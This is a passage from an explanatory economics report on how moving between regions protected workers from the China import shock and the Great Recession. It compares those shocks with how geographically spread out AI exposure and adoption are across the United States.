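The new jobs paid less than the old ones. Three-quarters of the new jobs outside manufacturing were in health care and education, retail, or restaurants and other leisure businesses. Most were in industries that pay similar workers less than manufacturing does. Of the net gain of 21 jobs per 1,000 residents, 13 were in the lowest-paid third of jobs and only one was in the highest-paid third. College graduates took about nine-tenths of the net gain. The number of employed people without a degree did not catch up with other zones until 2019.

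Autor and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for why places, surprisingly, attracted people after losing their main industry. In their account, as former factory workers grow old there, Social Security and Medicare bring in federal money, which pays for local health care. Nurses and other staff move in to provide that care, and their children need teachers. This is consistent with which industries grew, but the researchers have not tested it.

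### A new generation of workers

Few of the new jobs went to people who had worked in the factories. Autor and colleagues split the total gain in jobs into the flows of people entering and leaving work in a zone.

| Flow of workers, 2000 to 2019 | Effect on jobs in an exposed zone, per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 |
|---|---|
| More workers who were under 18 in 2000 | +16.8 |
| More adults who had no recorded job in 2000 | +10.4 |
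| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +2.9 |
| Fewer workers passing the age of 64 | +1.0 |
| Fewer workers arriving from jobs in other zones | −5.8 |
| More workers leaving employment | −4.2 |
| Total | +21.1 |

The two largest groups of new workers, young people and adults with no recorded job in 2000, had not been working when the shock began. The young workers started to arrive in large numbers around 2010, a decade after the shock. Exposed zones did not have unusually many children in 2000, so a large generation growing up does not fully explain their arrival. Most of these young workers were Hispanic Americans born in the United States, while fewer young white Americans took jobs in these zones than elsewhere. The adults with no recorded job in 2000 were almost all immigrants, probably taking their first job in the country.

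More than half of the decline in factory jobs came from young people no longer entering manufacturing. Factory workers who switched to other local industries account for only 14 percent of the decline, and for 6 percent of the growth in other jobs.

Fewer people moved into the zones exposed to Chinese import competition, as the theory predicts, but fewer people also left, which is the opposite of what it predicts. The drop in departures began within two years and was larger at first than in 2019. By 2019, the drop is clear among manufacturing workers, but the figures for people who had worked outside manufacturing are too imprecise to show whether fewer of them had left.

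The average also combines opposite responses from different groups. Per 1,000 residents, 7.6 fewer workers without a college degree left for jobs elsewhere, while 4.6 more graduates did. Departures of white workers fell, and departures of Black, Hispanic and other workers rose. Many people in exposed places therefore did leave for work elsewhere, but the group that lost the most factory jobs did so less than before.

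These figures miss some moves because they count people as movers only if they had a job in one zone in 2000 and in another in the later year. Someone who grew up in Texas and moved to North Carolina for a first job counts as a young entrant, and someone who left North Carolina and never worked again counts as having left employment. Some of the recovery that looks like generational change was therefore probably also migration by people starting their careers.

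### What happened to the factory workers

Autor and colleagues also followed everyone who had a manufacturing job in 2000 and was still under 65 at follow-up. In 2010, those from exposed zones were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job than similar workers from an average zone. By 2019 the gap had shrunk to 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

By 2019, these workers had changed industry more often and moved less. They were 2.5 percentage points more likely to work outside manufacturing in the same zone, 1.2 points less likely to still work in manufacturing there, and 1.6 points less likely to work in a different zone. Changing industry seems to have been the main way they found jobs again, although they filled only a small part of the new jobs around them.

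Import competition hurt workers mostly through lower pay, and the effect depended on what they had earned before. Autor and colleagues divided all American workers into three equal groups by their earnings in 2000, then adjusted the boundaries only for inflation. Factory workers from exposed zones who began in the middle group were 1.9 percentage points less likely to be in the top group by 2019. About two-thirds of this difference was among people who had kept a manufacturing job in the same zone, so import competition could hold back people's earnings even if they were never displaced. Those who began in the bottom group were 1.6 points less likely to have reached the top group and 0.9 points less likely to have a job at all. Those who began in the top group had no clear lasting loss.

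*Trade Adjustment*, an earlier paper by Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2014), used Social Security records to estimate lost earnings among people who had worked in manufacturing in 1991. It measured exposure to Chinese imports by each person's industry, not by place. From 1992 to 2007, someone from a heavily exposed industry earned less in total than someone from a lightly exposed one, by 46 percent of one year's initial pay. For a person who started on $40,000 a year, that is $18,400 over the 16 years, or about $1,150 a year. This average includes many people who kept their jobs, so it is not an estimate of the earnings lost from a layoff.

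People with low initial wages, short tenure or a weak attachment to the labor force lost the most, while high earners lost little. High earners could change employers without much loss of pay, and those who left their employer were more likely to leave manufacturing. Low-wage workers usually moved to another manufacturing industry, where they were often exposed to Chinese imports again. Although the shock was geographically concentrated, it was spread across the industries that would hire these workers.

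### Immigrants moved more, but few lived there

A place can also adjust through the people who move most readily. In the United States these are often immigrants, who tend to have fewer local family ties. In *Trading Places*, Autor and colleagues compared how the native-born and foreign-born working-age populations changed between 2000 and 2018. The foreign-born population grew 2.8 percentage points less per decade in zones heavily exposed to Chinese imports than in lightly exposed ones. For people born in the United States, the difference was 0.6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

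Immigrants' moves still did little for the exposed places, because few immigrants lived there. They were 8.5 percent of working-age residents in heavily exposed zones and 14.1 percent in lightly exposed ones. American manufacturing had mostly moved to small towns in the Midwest and Southeast by 1980, before immigration from Latin America peaked, and later immigrants mostly settled near earlier ones. Autor and colleagues calculate that the lower number of immigrants provided only 17.5 percent of the population decline that heavily exposed zones needed to keep their employment rates in line with the others. They reach even that figure by assuming that the loss of people did not itself eliminate jobs.

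People with at most a high school education left the exposed zones on balance, but the effect became clear only after a decade. By 2018, their number had grown about 1.9 points less per decade in a heavily exposed zone than in a lightly exposed one.

These results are hard to reconcile with *Places versus people*, where both the working-age population and the number of foreign-born workers grew faster in exposed zones. The population figures may differ because the studies adjust for different characteristics of places. *Trading Places* adjusts for earlier population growth and many characteristics of each zone, including its initial share of immigrants, while the main estimates in *Places versus people* adjust only for region and manufacturing share. The studies also count different groups, residents in one and people with jobs in the other, but that does not explain the gap in the population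 figures. The long-run estimates by Foschi and colleagues point to fewer jobs and fewer people in exposed zones.

Researchers therefore still disagree about whether the exposed places had grown or shrunk by 2019. The evidence on the factory workers is firmer because it comes from tracking the same people over time. It shows that they did not leave in greater numbers.

### Other countries

Autor and colleagues cite studies from Germany, Norway, Spain, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Australia in which regions that competed with Chinese imports also lost manufacturing jobs, and other local industries did not make up for them while the shock lasted. As in the United States, workers in the affected industries in Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom changed firms and industries more often than other workers, but their earnings grew more slowly.

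Germany and Switzerland, which greatly increased their exports to China, lost fewer jobs to Chinese import competition than the United States and the United Kingdom, which did not. In Japan, regions whose industries faced rising Chinese imports gained jobs, because their factories could use cheap Chinese parts and export more.

Autor and colleagues cite Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak's work on Brazil's trade opening as an example of how a local shock can reinforce itself and last a long time. Firms benefit from being near one another, so when some close, the place becomes less attractive to the rest and to new ones. Demand for workers may therefore keep falling while they wait for it to return.

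### How much relief a diffuse shock would take away

In the two-town example, free movement recovered half of the loss when only one town was hit, and none when both were. The China shock was close to the first case, but factory workers in exposed zones became less likely to work elsewhere. If they gained so little from healthier regions, similar workers would lose little more if those regions were hit too. A shock that hits everywhere would therefore take away less relief in practice than in theory, at least for established workers without a degree.

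How far this argument applies depends on why people stayed. Autor and colleagues suggest that people may have lacked savings or had family nearby, either of which would keep them in place in any kind of shock. Another possible reason is that housing became cheaper where jobs were lost while public benefits continued, so staying made financial sense. A diffuse shock would weaken this last reason, because housing in those places would no longer be cheaper than elsewhere.

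The third possible reason is that Chinese imports also hit the places where these workers would have gone, just as a fall in car sales hits both Michigan and Ohio. In *Trading Places*, Autor and colleagues tested this by also accounting for import shocks in each zone's likely destinations. When they picked destinations with a similar mix of immigrants, worse shocks there reduced departures. When they picked destinations by distance, the estimate had the same sign but was imprecise. In both versions, the estimated effect of a zone's own exposure barely changed, so import shocks elsewhere probably explain only a small part of why people stayed.

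A diffuse shock could do more harm to people who have not yet settled. After the China shock, 5.8 fewer workers per 1,000 residents came to exposed zones from jobs elsewhere, and many young people without a degree took their first jobs in other places or industries. If demand for their kind of work fell everywhere, they could protect themselves only by choosing a different occupation.

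## What moving was worth in the Great Recession

Chinese imports left most of the country unharmed, so factory workers who lost their jobs could move to places with healthier job markets. Far fewer places were healthy in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. National unemployment rose from 5 to 10 percent, and employment per person fell 4 percent even in San Antonio, one of the stronger large cities. This recession is the closest measured case of employers cutting jobs nearly everywhere at once, and Yagan used it to estimate how much people in the worst-hit places gained from being able to leave.

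### Following people instead of places

Employment figures for Phoenix in 2011 leave out residents who had moved to San Antonio and found work, and they include people who arrived after the recession began. To follow each area's original residents, Yagan used tax records, which give people's addresses and wages each year. The sample is 60.3 million men who were between 25 and 59 in 2006. Yagan assigned each man to the commuting zone where he lived that year, then checked whether he had a job anywhere in the continental United States in 2011. Yagan counted a man as employed if he earned more than $15,000 in the year, about what full-time work at the federal minimum wage pays.

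This gives two numbers for each zone:

change for the place = employment rate of its 2011 residents − employment rate of its 2006 residents

change for the people = 2011 employment rate of its 2006 residents − 2006 employment rate of the same people

If moving fully protected people from local shocks, the change for the people would be the same in every zone, however badly the zone did. If moving gave no protection, the change for the people would equal the change for their zone.

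Employment fell almost as much among a zone's original residents, including those who left, as it did in the zone itself. For each percentage point by which a zone's employment rate fell more than average, the rate among its original residents fell 0.93 points more than average. They therefore bore 93 percent of the local shock, and migratory insurance covered the other 7 percent. The raw figures for men aged 35 to 49 in 2006 are similar. In the hardest-hit zones, home to a quarter of the population, 71.7 percent of the men living there in 2011 had jobs, compared with 71.9 percent of the men who had lived there in 2006, including those who had left.

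Yagan also split the men by age, marital status, number of children, home ownership and earnings. No group avoided more than a fifth of its local shock by moving. Lower rents and government benefits helped somewhat more, offsetting as much as 30 percent of the differences between states in how far incomes fell.

The 7 percent applies only to the local part of the shock. At the average rate of insurance, moving would have spared Phoenix's original residents about 0.3 of the 4 local points and none of the 6 common points.

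### Why so many moves gave so little protection

By 2011, 13 percent of the men lived in a different commuting zone than in 2006. Yagan calculates that 2.4 percent would have been enough to even out the losses across most of the country, if the right people had moved to the right places.

An example with two areas of 1,000 men each shows why so few would be enough. In the weak area 676 men have jobs, and in the strong area 724 do. This gap of 4.8 percentage points is the one Yagan found between zones at the 10th and 90th percentiles. Suppose 24 men leave the weak area and all find work in the strong one, while 24 men without jobs move the other way, perhaps for cheaper housing. Each area still has the same number of jobs, but 700 of each area's original residents now have work (676 + 24 from the weak area and 724 − 24 from the strong one).

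Real moves were much less selective. Yagan breaks down the protection they gave into a product:

protection from moving = share of residents who moved × average improvement in the local employment rate × increase in a mover's own chance of a job per point of improvement

Suppose a zone's employment rate ends up 4 points below average. Yagan estimates that people who left such a zone moved to places that were, on average, only 0.8 points below average, an improvement of 3.2 points. Each point of improvement was associated with a rise of about 0.61 points in the mover's own chance of having a job. Multiplying 0.132 × 3.2 × 0.61 gives about 0.26 points, or about 6.5 percent of the 4-point shortfall, which is close to the insurance Yagan measured directly.

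One reason for the low figure is that many people move for reasons other than work. Whitaker (2022), in *Is the grass really greener?*, reports that since the mid-2000s only 50 to 60 percent of prime-age adults who moved between states have said they did so mainly for work, even counting moves to start or leave college. Someone who moves to be near their parents may well end up in a weaker labor market.

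### Fewer openings for newcomers

Moving seems to have worked better in the milder recession of 2001. When Yagan followed men from 2000 to 2005 in the same way, migratory insurance was 24 percent, more than three times as high as in the Great Recession. But this estimate depends on adjusting for the men's earlier earnings and family situation and for the makeup of each zone's population. When adjusted only for age, it was about zero.

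Comparing men with similar earnings gives firmer evidence. In both recessions, moving did little to protect men who had earned less than average. Among men who had earned between $45,000 and $60,000, moving offset 21 percent of the local shock in 2001 but only 2 percent in the Great Recession. Averaged over all earnings groups, the share of the shock that moving offset halved, from 17 percent to 8.5 percent.

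The product formula helps show what had changed for better-paid men. They moved less than in 2001, and so did everyone else. Migrants were also less likely to head for stronger areas, but this decline was no larger among high earners than among low earners. The improvement in a man's chance of a job when he reached a stronger area fell sharply, but only for high earners. Yagan estimates that this fall accounts for 80 percent of the drop in insurance between the two recessions.

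Yagan proposes job rationing as the explanation. If demand falls but wages do not, more people want jobs at the going wage than employers will hire, so employers have to choose, and they may prefer applicants who already live nearby and seem likely to stay. In 2001 the stronger cities had lost few jobs, and newcomers could still find openings. In the Great Recession San Antonio was doing better than Phoenix, but it had lost jobs too, and employers there may have hired unemployed locals before newcomers.

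Yagan calls this evidence suggestive. He did not observe employers turning newcomers away, and a change in the kind of people who moved could produce a similar pattern. But another test suggests that distance and poor information were not the main obstacles. It compared places like Phoenix, which was surrounded by other badly hit zones, with places like Fort Smith, on the border of Oklahoma and Arkansas, which had much healthier labor markets nearby. If the main problem had been that good jobs were too far away to reach or hear about, residents of places like Fort Smith should have escaped more of their local shock, but Yagan found no significant difference.

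If job rationing is the right explanation, moving recovers less of even the local difference during a widespread shock, because the stronger towns also have few vacancies. The two-town example did not capture this effect. The comparison suggests that moving helps least when the largest number of people need it, although two recessions are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Would they have lost their jobs anywhere?

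The 93 percent estimate is right only if people in Phoenix lost work because they lived there. For example, Phoenix may have had an unusually large number of construction workers, who would have lost their jobs in any city. Moving could not have helped them, so counting them would understate migratory insurance.

To deal with this, Yagan compared men who worked for the same company at similar pay but lived in different zones, such as Walmart employees in Phoenix and San Antonio. Among 3.1 million men at 1,266 companies, original residents bore 95 percent of the local shock, though the data are compatible with anything from about 63 percent upward. To reduce the effect of earlier moves by people with particular skills, Yagan also used the shock in each man's state of birth to predict the shock where he lived in 2006. This more precise check gave 94 percent.

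Unemployment benefits were another possible explanation. The government extended them from 26 weeks to as many as 99, with longer extensions in some states than in others, so some people may have chosen to stay and search less. When Yagan adjusted for the length of benefits, the result was still 93 percent.

Migration could also have narrowed the gaps between places before Yagan measured them, hiding some of the insurance it provided. To avoid this, Yagan predicted each zone's shock without using local data from after 2006. The shift-share measure combined each zone's 2006 industries with nationwide changes in those industries up to 2011. On this measure, residents bore 83 percent of the shock. With household debt as the predictor, they bore 109 percent, which would mean that moving gave no protection. Migratory insurance was therefore probably between zero and 17 percent. It was low in every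 version of the test, but the exact figure of 7 percent is less certain.

### Still out of work in 2015

Many people in hard-hit places were out of work long after the recession ended. Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, estimates that each extra percentage point of local unemployment between 2007 and 2009 lowered the employment rate of working-age people in 2015 by more than 0.3 points. (Hysteresis means that an effect outlasts its cause.) National unemployment had returned to 5 percent by then. Most of the people still without work had probably stopped looking, so they no longer counted as unemployed.

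In the working paper of the same title, Yagan (2017) followed about 1.36 million citizens who were between 30 and 49 in 2007, this time including women, and compared people of the same age, earnings and industry. By 2015 about 16 percent lived in a different commuting zone. An extra percentage point of local unemployment raised that share by only 0.07 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and earnings in other places made up for none of the lost income. Among people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, those in badly hit areas also did worse than those elsewhere, so local conditions after the layoff must have mattered. Yagan suggests that people's skills may have declined during long periods without work, or that local employers kept hiring too little.

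These results also allow a rough estimate of the damage from the common component, which comparisons between places cannot measure directly. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points. If each point lowered 2015 employment by about 0.3 points, as a local one did, the recession lowered it by about 4.6 × 0.3 = 1.4 points. Employment in this age group fell by 2.4 points in total after allowing for aging, so the recession would account for over half of the decline.

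This calculation assumes that a national shock harms people as much as a local shock of the same size. Yagan notes that it could harm them more, because people can move to another city more easily than to another country. The difference is probably small, since so few people escaped local shocks by moving. A national shock could instead do less harm, because production shifts more easily from Phoenix to San Antonio than from the United States to another country. The Federal Reserve can also lower interest rates in a national slump, but not for Phoenix alone.

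### How recessions change migration

Americans move less in recessions. Saks and Wozniak (2011), in *Labor Reallocation over the Business Cycle*, found this pattern throughout the postwar period, and changes in the differences between places did not explain it. The effect is modest. In the 2007 working-paper version, they estimate that when national employment is 4 percent below trend, the share of people who move between counties in a year falls by 0.24 percentage points, from an average of 6.1 percent. The drop is largest among the young, and men over 45 show no drop.

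The simple rule for deciding whether to move considers only the gap between two places, but Saks and Wozniak's results suggest that a decline shared by both also discourages people from moving. They give a major role to young workers' difficulty finding jobs during a slump, which fits Yagan's account of rationing.

The evidence is less clear on whether the people who still move in recessions choose better or worse destinations. Whitaker followed more than 10 million people through credit records from 1999 to 2021. In expansions, about 53 percent of movers went to a place with faster recent job growth than the one they had left. During and soon after recessions, only 40 to 45 percent did. But the average change in conditions was small and indistinguishable from zero.

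Dao, Furceri and Loungani reach a more favorable conclusion in *Regional Labor Market Adjustment in the United States*. They find that net migration between states responds more strongly to differences in demand during recessions than in normal times, mainly because more people move to states that are doing relatively well. Departures from the worst-hit states rise less, and only toward the end of the recession. Differences between states also grow in recessions because the hardest-hit industries, such as construction and car making, are concentrated in particular states.

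The two results can both be true. Whitaker counted everyone who moved between labor markets, most of whom moved between fairly similar places. Dao and colleagues measured how net flows respond when a state does unusually well or badly. A small shift in net flows can matter for a state's population even if nearly half of all movers go to a weaker labor market.

Other research also finds that migration worked fairly normally during the crisis. Foschi, House and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Labor Mobility and Unemployment over the Business Cycle* that an area has a net loss of about 47 people to migration for every 100 additional unemployed workers. In a typical year, a state with one extra percentage point of unemployment loses 0.30 percent of its population to migration. In 2008 and 2009, the figure was 0.23 percent.

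The result depends on removing long-run trends, such as decades of growth in the Sun Belt states, which the housing crash hit hardest. From the raw data, Foschi and colleagues would have found a loss of only 0.09 percent and might have concluded that migration had almost stopped responding.

This is compatible with Yagan's low estimate of migratory insurance. Yagan's later work also found that the population of hard-hit states fell, relative to its earlier trend, about as much as in past downturns. But when an area's population falls because fewer people move in, that doesn't help its laid-off workers get jobs elsewhere. Foschi and colleagues measured only total flows, not who moved.

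Their estimates for commuting zones also suggest that net migration would hardly respond to a shock that is the same everywhere. When a zone's unemployment rate rises by one percentage point, its net migration falls by 0.48 percent of its population. When the rate rises by one point in the zones it usually exchanges people with, its net migration rises by 0.45 percent of its population, although this second estimate is imprecise.

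### How far a recession resembles automation

In the Great Recession, house prices collapsed, households with large debts spent less, and local businesses lost customers. When spending recovers after a slump, employers may again want the kinds of workers they laid off. But if AI takes over insurance claims processing, insurers will have no reason to rehire claims processors, even in a boom. Automation could therefore do more lasting damage to an occupation than a recession does.

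But automation also raises output, while a recession lowers it. An insurer that handles claims more cheaply can lower its prices or pay more to its owners, which leaves customers or owners with more to spend on other things. Other employers may therefore be hiring while insurers cut jobs, and a newcomer to San Antonio might not face the shortage of openings that Yagan thinks held people back after 2007. So the low value of moving in the Great Recession doesn't show that moving will be worth little when AI displaces workers, even if AI affects every region at once.

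Yagan tried to rule out the possibility that people were losing their jobs because of their skills, regardless of where they lived. But AI could cause many workers to lose their jobs for that reason, and moving would then help only those who can also do different work.

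## How evenly AI exposure is spread across places

A displaced worker has little reason to move if AI is cutting the same jobs everywhere, but AI may not reach every place equally or at the same time. It is too early to map the jobs lost to AI, so researchers have mapped the work that AI could do and where people and firms use it. The work that AI could do is spread fairly evenly across the United States, but AI use varies much more from place to place.

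### From tasks to places

Most maps of AI exposure start from the scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human reviewers and an early version of the language model GPT-4 judged which tasks would take half the time or less with AI, either alone or with extra software built around it, and they mostly agreed.

To turn these scores into a map, researchers weight them by the jobs in each place:

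exposure of place i = sum over all occupations o of (share of i's jobs in occupation o × exposure of occupation o)

Suppose AI could speed up 50 percent of a clerk's tasks and 10 percent of a builder's. A town where 30 percent of workers are clerks and 70 percent are builders has an exposure of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10 = 22 percent. In a town with equal numbers of each, exposure is 30 percent.

On such a map, places differ only in their mix of occupations. A clerk gets the same score in Manhattan as in rural Ohio, even if one writes reports all day and the other mostly deals with visitors. The reviewers also had the AI of early 2023 in mind, so the scores probably miss some tasks that AI can do now.

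### AI and Chinese imports compared

EIG used these scores to compare exposure to AI with exposure to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. For 82 percent of American workers, exposure to the imports was zero because Chinese imports did not grow in their industries. About 5 percent of workers, or 6 million people, were in industries where Chinese imports grew by an amount equal to at least 15 percent of the industry's output. In footwear, the increase equaled 77 percent of output.

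Industries exposed to Chinese imports, such as shoemaking, clustered in particular towns, so the ten most exposed commuting zones had 5.8 times the average exposure. The next 40 zones had 3.2 times the average, and the 50 after those had 2.1 times. For AI, the ten most exposed zones have 1.2 times the average exposure, because every town has people who keep accounts, answer customers and fill in forms.

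These ratios determine how much of a job loss is local, and so how much moving can help. Suppose a shock eliminates 2 percent of jobs in the average zone, and each zone's losses are proportional to its exposure.

| Percent of jobs lost | Spread like Chinese imports | Spread like AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Average zone | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ten most exposed zones | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| Difference between them | 9.6 | 0.4 |

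Someone who moves from one of the ten worst-hit zones to an average one avoids about 83 percent of the loss in the first case and 17 percent in the second. These figures assume that exposure leads to job losses at the same rate everywhere, which nobody has shown.

The ratios don't measure how large the loss would be. EIG's exposed group ranges from less than 1 percent to 27 percent of the workforce, depending on the cutoff. At 27 percent, its share of the workforce is 5.7 times that of the group most exposed to Chinese imports. An evenly spread shock could therefore be small enough that few people would notice it, or much larger than the Great Recession.

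### Higher exposure in large, educated cities

AI exposure differs somewhat between places. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* finds that it is highest in places with many well-paid office workers, such as San Jose, San Francisco, New York and Washington, and low in Las Vegas, Toledo and Fort Wayne. Earlier automation had the opposite pattern, mostly affecting routine work in smaller and less educated places. EIG also finds that the commuting zones most exposed to AI have more college graduates than average.

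Brookings reports that 43 percent of workers in San Jose could see AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31 percent in Las Vegas. But its method note describes an average of occupations' scores weighted by local employment, so the figures may be closer to the average share of tasks exposed. Either way, exposure differs more between individual cities than between types of place. It averages 35 percent in highly urban counties and 30 percent in rural ones.

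As a rough calculation, if AI eliminated a tenth of the exposed work in both San Jose and Las Vegas, San Jose would lose 4.3 percent of all its work and Las Vegas 3.1 percent. AI would have to eliminate 40 percent of the exposed work to open a gap of 4.8 points, as large as the one Yagan found between strong and weak areas in the Great Recession. San Jose would then have lost about 17 percent of all its work and Las Vegas about 12 percent, so moving to Las Vegas would do little to help displaced workers from San Jose.

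The differences look larger when the scores are based on what people use AI for. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, used data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and gave twice as much weight to tasks that people handed over to Claude as to tasks they worked on with it. Exposure on this measure ranges from 13 to 17 percent in places such as Massachusetts, New York, California and Washington, D.C., and from 10 to 11 percent in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. These are still national scores for each occupation, weighted by local jobs, so Nevada ranks last because of the work its residents do, regardless of how much they use AI.

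### Where firms and people use AI

Actual AI use varies more than exposure. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American businesses said they had recently used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a regular, representative survey. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on the same survey, puts that share at 32 percent around the turn of the year, when 18 percent of firms used AI.

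Washington, D.C., Arizona and Colorado had the highest rates of business use of AI in the first half of 2026, according to O'Bannon (2026), *Washington, D.C., Arizona, and Colorado Lead in Reported Business AI Use*. The rate was 27.7 percent in Washington, D.C., 24.4 percent in Arizona and 13.5 percent in West Virginia, compared with 18.9 percent nationally. These figures come from the company Resume Now's analysis of the Census survey, which 方 (2026) describes in a Taiwanese news report, *美國企業AI導入速度不同調 各州使用率差異顯著*. California and Texas were only slightly above average, at 20.8 percent each. Poleg cautions in *Business AI use by state* that sampling variation limits precise comparisons between states, so small differences in rank mean little.

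Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of working-age people who use AI, at work or otherwise. It uses anonymous records of which AI services people open on computers running Microsoft software, adjusted for access to computers and the internet and scaled to match a national estimate of about 31 percent. The share was 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones. Rural counties have almost as much exposed work as urban ones on the Brookings measure, but their working-age residents are about half as likely to use AI.

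Some of this difference has little to do with jobs. Thirteen of the 15 counties with the highest use have an exceptionally large share of people aged 18 to 24, and most have a college nearby. But counties with more jobs in professional services, information, finance and health care also have higher use, even after adjusting for age, income and how urban they are. Too few people in the smallest counties appear in the data, so the estimates there depend almost entirely on neighboring counties, age and whether the county is rural. This makes the size of the rural gap less certain than its direction.

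The states where businesses use AI most are only partly the same as those where individuals do. Utah ranks high on both measures, and Maryland has the highest share of individual users, at 36.3 percent, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). Arizona leads in business use but is not among Microsoft's top five states for individual use.

Use of Claude is becoming more even across states. Measured by use per working-age person, the top five states accounted for 30 percent of the total in August 2025 and 24 percent in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). If people in every state used Claude equally, five states would account for about 10 percent. The gap is closing more slowly than before. At the latest pace, it would take five to nine years to disappear, compared with Anthropic's earlier estimate of two to five. Claude users are not typical of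 all AI users, so other products may be spreading at a different pace.

### Adoption and job loss can happen in different places

A place can have a high rate of AI use without losing jobs. Lawyers in Washington may use AI to take on more cases, and Muro and colleagues cite research by Alexis Antoniades and others that found AI adoption creates jobs and attracts educated workers. AI adoption in one place may also eliminate work in another, as with the cuts to Uber's global customer service team. A West Virginia firm that never uses AI could lose a contract to a competitor that does.

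Differences in timing could make a shock look local for a while even if it eventually reaches everywhere. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, project how AI agents, which carry out whole sequences of tasks, might affect five technology centers up to 2030. They assume that the San Francisco Bay Area is 6 to 12 months ahead of Seattle, Austin and Boston and 18 months ahead of New York. These lags are model inputs based partly on where patents and investment are concentrated, not observed differences in job losses.

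If the assumed lags were right, a Bay Area worker who moved to New York would gain about a year and a half before facing the same problem again. In the two-town example, even a cheap move took four years to pay for itself. A short delay between cities would be more useful to someone who needed time to learn a new occupation, or who was near retirement and could move cheaply.

### Jobs that people can do from anywhere

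Some jobs already have a national labor market. Suppose an insurer in Connecticut hires claims processors who work from home in any state. Applicants in Ohio and Texas compete for the same openings, and if the insurer uses AI to do the work instead, those openings disappear for both. Applicants have the same chance of getting such a job, at the same pay, in either state, so moving between them makes no difference.

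Remote work normally helps people through a local slump by letting them look for jobs in cities with stronger job markets without selling a house or leaving family behind. AI may weaken this option more than it weakens moving, because remote jobs consist largely of writing, analysis and other computer work, which is highly exposed to AI.

Remote work can also spread job losses across more places than a map of employers would show. The claims processors' jobs may count as Connecticut jobs, but the people who lose them live and shop elsewhere. Each of their towns might lose two or three salaries, too few to show up in a local study. Some of these job markets are not fully national, because some employers want staff in the office part of the week or recruit only in certain states.

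### Why local estimates do not add up to a national one

As more data on job losses become available, an obvious way to measure AI's effect is to compare places that adopted it heavily with places that did not. Suppose the true relationship is

change in employment in place i = common effect + b × AI adoption in place i

The common effect is everything AI does to the whole country at once. For example, if AI makes goods cheaper, people everywhere have more money to spend, and if laid-off workers spend less, firms everywhere may lose sales. We can estimate b by comparing places, but not the common effect, because the comparison removes it, just as it removed the common component of the shocks in the migration studies. In the example below, b is −1, and adoption is 2 in one town and 1 in the other.

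| Common effect | Change in high-adoption town | Change in low-adoption town | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 percent | +1 percent | +2 percent | −1 point |
| 0 | −2 percent | −1 percent | −1 point |
| −3 percent | −5 percent | −4 percent | −1 point |

A researcher who sees only the difference between the two towns would get the same result in all three cases, although employment rises in both towns in the first case and collapses in the last. Multiplying b by the country's average adoption therefore does not give the national effect.

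Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how much the spread of AI exposure across places can matter. Huang compared 722 US commuting zones between 2010 and 2021, before generative AI such as ChatGPT. The AI studied was mainly machine learning, image and speech recognition, and self-driving vehicles in warehouses and factories. Huang had no direct data on local adoption, so he estimated it from each zone's mix of industries and the share of firms in each industry that use AI (a shift-share measure). To avoid mistaking an American boom for an effect of AI, Huang predicted adoption from European firms' use of AI and each zone's industries in 1990.

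In a zone at the 75th percentile of AI adoption, the employment-to-population ratio fell by 1.25 percentage points more than in a zone at the 25th percentile, and wages fell by about 3 percent more, though the wage estimate is less precise. Adoption did not predict changes in employment between 1980 and 2010, which makes it less likely that high-adoption zones were already in decline. Huang also adjusted for industrial robots and Chinese imports. Alessandra Bonfiglioli and colleagues, whom Huang cites, measured exposure by the growth of AI-related professions and also found larger job losses in more exposed zones.

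The losses fell mainly on manufacturing and lower-skilled services, on people without a degree, and on workers under 26 or over 45. College graduates had no clear loss. This is almost the reverse of what you would expect from a map of exposure to generative AI, perhaps because Huang studied older technology. Another possible reason is that highly exposed workers benefit when AI makes them more productive.

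Huang's main estimate implies that one additional AI-using firm per thousand lowers a zone's employment-to-population ratio by about 0.75 points relative to other zones. To find the national effect, Huang built a model of many regions that trade with one another. Firms can pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, which does some tasks more cheaply than workers. Adoption displaces workers from those tasks but also raises output and incomes, and people spend part of the extra income on local services and other work that AI cannot do. Huang set the model's parameters to reproduce the local estimates exactly.

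AI's effect on national employment and wages depends mainly on how much cheaper AI is than a worker. If AI saves 27 percent of the cost of a task, one additional AI-using firm per thousand raises the share of the population employed nationally by 0.14 percentage points and wages by about 1 percent, even though zones with more AI do worse than the rest. If AI saves much less, displacement outweighs the gain in income, and national employment falls. Huang considers savings below 30 percent realistic. Across that range, the effect on employment runs from −0.20 to +0.15 percentage points, and the effect on wages from −0.8 to +1 percent.

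The positive end of this range deserves some caution because the 27 percent figure comes from experiments with generative AI in writing and customer service, while the local estimates describe earlier technology. The same scenario also implies that one more AI-using firm per thousand would raise national output by more than 5 percent, which is hard to believe. Huang's model is more convincing as evidence that local losses can accompany a national gain than as a forecast of that gain's size.

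It also cannot show whether moving would help, because Huang assumes that workers never move between regions. The model leaves out differences in skill and the difficulty of changing jobs, so when incomes rise and restaurants hire more people, a displaced clerk can take one of the new jobs without retraining or a spell of unemployment.

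## Why a spread-out shock may be easier to absorb

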